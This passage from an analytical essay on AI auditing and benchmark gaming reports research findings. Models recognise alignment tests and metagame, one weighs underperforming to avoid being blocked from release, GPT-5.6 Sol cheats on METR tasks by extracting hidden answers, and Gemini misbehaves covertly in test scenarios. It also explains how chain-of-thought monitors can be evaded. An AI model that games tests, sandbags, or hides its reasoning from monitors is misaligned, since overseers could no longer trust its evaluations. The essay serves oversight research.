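The proposal includes several measures to make auditors more independent. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient firm. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. The pollution audits in Gujarat are a good reason to take payment seriously, though that experiment changed several things at once. The proposal also includes a body that would audit the auditors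 and could withdraw their accreditation. This might serve some of the same purpose as the repeat readings in Gujarat.

Brundage and colleagues fear that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise", so they want auditors to define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected, and to protect those measures from gaming. A company that doesn't know exactly what an auditor will examine is less able to concentrate on it. Audit findings would also lapse when the conditions behind them changed, so a company couldn't rely on an old certificate for a new model. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI systems and would gain business from it, but these recommendations would also make their work harder.

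Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the White House accord doesn't define who may conduct an assessment or what independence means. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls and still keep its promise as fully as one that hired a demanding auditor. Another commercial auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that auditors who do the work properly need protection from being undercut by those who don't. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and both auditors stand to gain from stricter rules about who may compete with them. But they are right about the incentive, because a company has little reason to pay for a thorough audit if every audit satisfies the accord equally.

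### For and against compliance reviews

Some outside checks cover only whether a company has followed its own policy. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a third party reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. Illinois will require independent compliance audits of large developers.

Compliance reviews have the advantage that reviewers can answer the question they are given. A reviewer can establish whether the board received a risk report before a model's release. Judging whether the risk was acceptable is much harder, given that Anthropic's own scientists could not settle whether some models had crossed a threshold. A compliance review can also expose decoupling, because the reviewer would find out if nobody had opened the policy. Without a review, the public has only the company's word that it did what it said, which Williams and Freund compare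 to a company grading its own homework.

The main objection to these reviews is that they favour companies that promise little. Suppose one company promises ten safeguards and delivers eight, while another promises three and delivers all of them. The first has kept 80 per cent of its promises and the second 100 per cent, although the first has nearly three times as many safeguards. If regulators or customers pay attention to the result, the easiest way for the first company to improve it is to delete the two promises it did not keep.

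A review can also enforce a useless procedure. Bromley and Powell expected closer monitoring to produce this kind of means-ends decoupling. Like the DNA laboratories, a safety team could meet every written requirement, running each listed test and filing each report on time, while the most serious danger was something the list left out.

A reviewer who also judges the policy itself would avoid part of this problem. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do both, and New York plans to have outside experts examine the frameworks as well as requiring companies to have them. Anthropic's policy provides for outside reviewers to examine the reasoning in its Risk Reports with little or no redaction. But according to Williams and Freund, version 3.0 required this only when a model had reached a very high level of capability and Anthropic had significantly redacted the published report. In February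 the company said its current models did not yet require outside review, though it was already running trials.

Judging a safety policy is harder than checking whether a company complies with it, because experts may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate. It also takes more of the company's time, since reviewers need long conversations with the people who do the safety research. This may still be worthwhile if the reviewers find faults the company's own staff missed. There are no good figures yet for how many hours these reviews take or how many faults they find.

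### Funders of AI safety non-profits

Many non-profits that study AI risk or evaluate models depend on grants, so funders' metrics could displace their goals, as can happen in other charities. For example, a funder that counts published evaluations might lead a group to test many models superficially instead of studying one dangerous behaviour for a year.

There are hardly any published first-hand accounts of a funder's metric changing the work of an AI safety non-profit, and nothing comparable to the interviews with fieldworkers in Ghana or with Benjamin's neighbourhood groups. Grantees may be unwilling to criticise a funder in public when few others would support their work. Their funders may also rely more on personal trust than on figures, like most of the wealthy donors interviewed for the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

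## AI safety tests and benchmarks as targets

Safety frameworks and system cards depend on tests of the models. Many of these tests are benchmarks, standard sets of problems that produce a score for comparing one model with another. A score can become misleading because the model has learned to recognise the test, because the developer has tuned the model or the entries it submits to suit the test, or because the company has moved its safety work towards whatever the test covers. Only the third is goal displacement, since the first two can happen without any change in what the company's safety staff do.

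### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will look safer than it is.

The simplest way to look for evaluation awareness is to read the chain of thought, the text in which many models work through a problem before answering. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported on an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI was training it by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over part of this training, the model went from writing that it was in an alignment test in 2 per cent of such test runs to writing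 so in 20.6 per cent.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined the same training more closely. Although the model had not trained on alignment tests, it increasingly wrote about how someone might grade or monitor its work, which OpenAI calls metagaming. It did this on tests of both ability and alignment. On a test of whether it would falsify a log, it considered whether the scoring might depend on particular keywords. Its reasoning on that test stayed about the same length, so the increase didn't come simply from writing more.

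Incentives seem to have affected how often remarks about the evaluation appeared. In one version of a test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would stop the company from releasing it, while in another, scoring below the threshold would stop the release. The remarks became much more common during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform.

The model's rate of misbehaviour on the alignment tests went up and down during this training but ended close to where it began. After later safety training, metagaming on the log test fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of runs, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write about the test. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1 to 58.3 per cent.

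Newer models can often recognise a test when someone asks them to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced awareness of being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training.

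Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. The scores also depend on how researchers collect the transcripts. Differences in which model wrote the real conversations accounted for 11.25 per cent of the variation in verdicts on those conversations, enough to change the models' ranking.

A model's chain of thought can fail to reveal its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six openly available models. In every model, a simple classifier could use this activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance, but at least 93.9 per cent of the model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The prompts that looked most test-like internally were hardly more likely than others to produce a remark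 about testing. In the two models whose training stages are public, the internal distinction existed before the developers trained them to follow instructions. However, benchmark questions differ from ordinary chat in many ways, and an internal difference doesn't show that a model acts on it.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they are aware of being tested is mixed. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported that suppressing this awareness made covert harmful behaviour more common, while strengthening it made such behaviour less common. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which voiced awareness had little effect on behaviour, and another in which only five of 25 models changed their compliance rate by more than 1 per cent.

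*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that a simulated scenario might be a test in 12 of 20 runs. No model from another company did so in more than two of 20. Gemini misbehaved covertly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. There were too few runs to show much, but there is no sign that the model behaved better when it suspected a test.

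Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested. An evaluator that cared only about producing verdicts would have had no reason to withhold this one.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

A model can also spoil a test by cheating. In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures how much AI models can do on their own, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

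METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another it used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests that would judge its work. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

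| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. It is this high because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The drawback of counting cheating as failure is that a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

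METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That was a reasonable way to handle unreliable test results, but the conclusion depends partly on figures that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve the report. METR says that it did not change any conclusions as a result, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

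METR found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had detected such behaviour and shared incidents. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A company that wanted only a good score would welcome such a drop in recorded misbehaviour without asking what caused it.

### Choosing the best of 27 variants

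Developers sometimes inflate scores. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard on which users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena calculates each model's score from these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena let some companies test several variants of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

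Publishing only the best of several scores raises the published score even if every copy of the model tested is identical. Suppose a model's true score is 1,200 and its measured scores follow a bell curve around that value, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. A company that tests one copy will score 1,200 on average. If it tests ten copies and publishes the best result, it can expect about 1,215, and with 27 copies about 1,220.

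Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of the gap between the two versions may reflect a real difference in quality, so choosing the higher scorer could also give users a better model.

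It is unclear how much any company gained in practice, because Singh and colleagues did not have the scores of the private variants. Their simulation figures are also inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place and about 50 from testing 20 in another. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. The experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on the simulation, though, and anyone with access could repeat it.

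Companies can also train on data from the leaderboard. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, the model's win rate on a similar test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it improved little on other tasks. Similarly, the Kenyan pupils scored better on the exam that earned prizes but not on the separate one.

Arena measures what users like rather than how safe a model is, so tuning a model to score well on it isn't evidence that anyone neglected safety. The tuning could displace a company's goal of building a useful product if engineers stopped fixing faults that Arena's users rarely notice. Showing that this had happened would require records of what the engineers worked on before the tuning.

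### OpenAI's audit of a coding benchmark

Scores can also rise without anyone planning it. In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix 500 real faults in public software without seeing the tests that check its work. OpenAI created this set in 2024 by having engineers review an earlier benchmark, and the industry adopted it widely.

In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4 per cent of the problems had serious flaws. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. Others checked for fixes to separate faults that the description left out.

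The flawed problems make up about 16 per cent of the set, or 82 problems. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84 per cent. The best published score had reached 80.9 per cent, which left little room for honest improvement.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. Its GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of certain problems or their original solutions. Given only a problem's reference number, the Google model reproduced parts of both. The likely cause is that developers train models on public software, which includes the fixes the benchmark is based on, so this could have happened without anyone intending to cheat.

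OpenAI stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of such contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now also labels the older benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI has a commercial interest in which benchmarks the industry uses, but at least for this benchmark it did the opposite of surrogation by publishing evidence against its own model and giving up a measure it had helped to create.

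Test errors can overstate or understate a model's danger, and the difference matters for safety. If a model has memorised answers to a test of dangerous ability, it may look more dangerous than it is, and the company may add safeguards it doesn't need. Flawed problems in such a test may make the model look less dangerous than it is. A model that recognises an alignment test may also look safer than it is, which could lead a company to release it too soon.

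### Have tests redirected safety work?

*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, makes the best-known argument that safety benchmarks could misdirect research. They used dozens of models' results on ordinary tests to score each model's general ability, then compared these scores with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general ability. A company could therefore build a more capable model and present its higher safety score as progress in safety, without having done any extra safety work.

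Suppose a company's new model scores 80 on a safety benchmark, and its predecessor scored 70. If other equally capable models typically score 79, the company's safety work probably accounts for at most one of the ten points. A safety team that spent a year on this benchmark would have added little to the gain that greater capability would have brought anyway.

A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate with ability. More capable models may give fewer false answers, which benefits users whatever the cause. The correlation also shows only that a company could mislead the public or waste its researchers' time. To show displacement, one would need to know what the safety team worked on before the benchmark became important, and whether the work it abandoned would have reduced risk more.

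*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, summer 2026) cites a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology which found that far more attention and money go into testing models before release than into monitoring them in use. One reason may be that pre-release tests produce a figure to publish at launch. But the imbalance alone doesn't show displacement, because companies may never have monitored their models more than they do now and may simply have started with the easier task.

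OpenAI's conduct in METR's evaluation is some evidence that benchmarks need not displace a company's own safety goals. The company had monitored its own staff's use of its models, shared incidents with METR, and refrained from training the model to produce innocent-looking reasoning. None of this would raise a benchmark score, and some of it exposed faults in a product it was about to sell. But the employee who led Anthropic's policy revision worried that the old policy had drawn security staff away from less glamorous protections, and a benchmark could have the same effect.

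### The measurement trap

Gasser and colleagues argue that AI oversight has a more basic problem than a few bad tests. They start from Goodhart's law and add that evaluators face the same competitive pressures as the companies they assess. In most fields, someone has to study a measure to work out how to game it, but they argue that with AI this step disappears, because benchmarks become "direct inputs to the reward function" that the model learns to satisfy. A better test would therefore help only temporarily. They conclude that every measure will decay, and that regulators need institutions to detect when it has.

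In reinforcement learning, the reward function is the rule by which a grader scores a model's attempts. If a developer uses a benchmark's own problems as training tasks, the benchmark does become an input to that function. But the best-documented cases of inflated scores had other causes. Models apparently learned answers to SWE-bench Verified from public text, and on Arena, people chose which variant to publish and how much of the leaderboard's data to train on. Human decisions therefore still matter more than Gasser and colleagues suggest, and rules about those decisions could help.

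OpenAI's training of o3 is a better check on the claim, because the company had kept alignment tests out of it. The model's behaviour on these tests did not improve as training went on, as it should have if every test fed directly into training, and the tests continued to reveal misbehaviour. Keeping them out of training evidently preserved much of their value.

The same case also gives Gasser and colleagues some support, since by the end the model wrote ten times as often about being tested. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards a general habit of working out what a grader wants, which then carries over to tests the model hasn't seen. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple task on which a model came to follow hints about reward more than direct instructions as training progressed. If this explanation is right, a developer can't prevent evaluation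 awareness just by keeping the test problems secret.

OpenAI also warns of a slower way for tests to influence training. Developers catch a model misbehaving in real use, turn the incident into a new test, and work on the model until it passes. This is a sensible way to fix a fault, but it could also favour models that are better at hiding it.

Many measures may well lose some, but not all, of their accuracy when they become targets. English hospitals gamed their waiting times, but patients' own accounts still showed a real improvement. By OpenAI's account, SWE-bench Verified seems to have been useful for a while, before the leading models came close to its limit. A regulator needs to know how much accuracy a particular measure has lost, which it can't work out from the general claim that all measures decay.

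The argument is also mainly about whether outsiders can trust the figures, which they could stop doing even if every safety team kept to its original goal. A team could also abandon its goal in favour of a benchmark that remained accurate.

### Better tests and their limits

Developers can keep test problems private, as OpenAI recommends after its audit. It points to GDPVal, a set of work tasks that professionals wrote privately. Such tests cost more to produce and mark, and they don't stay private for long if evaluators send them through a company's own systems, because the company can record them. Singh and colleagues found that entering three variants on Arena instead of one raised the share of prompts they collected from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Outsiders can't easily find faults in a secret test. A model may also recognise a test even if it has never seen the problems, as the o3 training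 shows.

Li and colleagues suggest that evaluators should measure how easily models can recognise each test and publish this with the results. Readers could then give less weight to a good score on an obvious test. The measurement wouldn't show whether a model had behaved differently because it recognised the test, and asking a model about tests may itself prompt it to mention them.

Gasser and colleagues want to replace a single overall score with several measures, each covering one aspect of a system. The experiments by Choi and colleagues support this, since managers paid on several measures were less likely to mistake a measure for the goal. But several measures can conflict, and someone has to decide which matters most. A company that publishes ten results can also draw attention to the best one, much as Arena's favoured companies could with their variants. Heidari and colleagues measured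 evaluation awareness in several ways, and the results often conflicted, which was informative but didn't settle how aware the models were.

Gasser and colleagues also propose that every major evaluation should lapse after a set time unless someone shows that it still works. Warning signs would include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, or scores that improve while results in real use don't. The right expiry date is hard to choose. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified after 18 months, so a two-year limit would have left it in use for six months too long. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue on theoretical grounds that nobody can determine in advance how much pressure will make an imperfect measure fail. Frequently replacing tests also makes trends harder to follow, as happened when the questions in the Foundation Model Transparency Index changed.

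Another precaution is to ensure that the grader used in training is not given the model's chain of thought. If the grader penalises suspicious remarks there, the model may learn to leave out the remarks and keep the behaviour. A grader that scores only the model's actions and answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, which can then still be of some use for monitoring. METR praised OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, partly for this reason.

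A grader that can't see the model's reasoning may reward cheating if the finished work looks correct. Developers can reduce this risk by having a separate monitor read the reasoning and report problems to staff without affecting the model's reward. Even then, the reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI says that metagaming could continue without appearing in the text, and Heidari and colleagues found only a weak link between what models registered internally and what they wrote.

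The best check may be to compare test results with what models do in real use, as researchers compared clinics' vaccination records with household surveys. OpenAI has begun to do this for metagaming. In the samples they checked, its reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 per cent of staff coding conversations and about 0.03 per cent of the model's turns in ChatGPT. Those rates are far lower than on the alignment tests, but they come from different models and count only metagaming that the models put in writing. Ordinary users also seldom give a model the opportunities for misconduct that alignment tests are designed to create, so a company would have to examine many conversations to find comparable cases.
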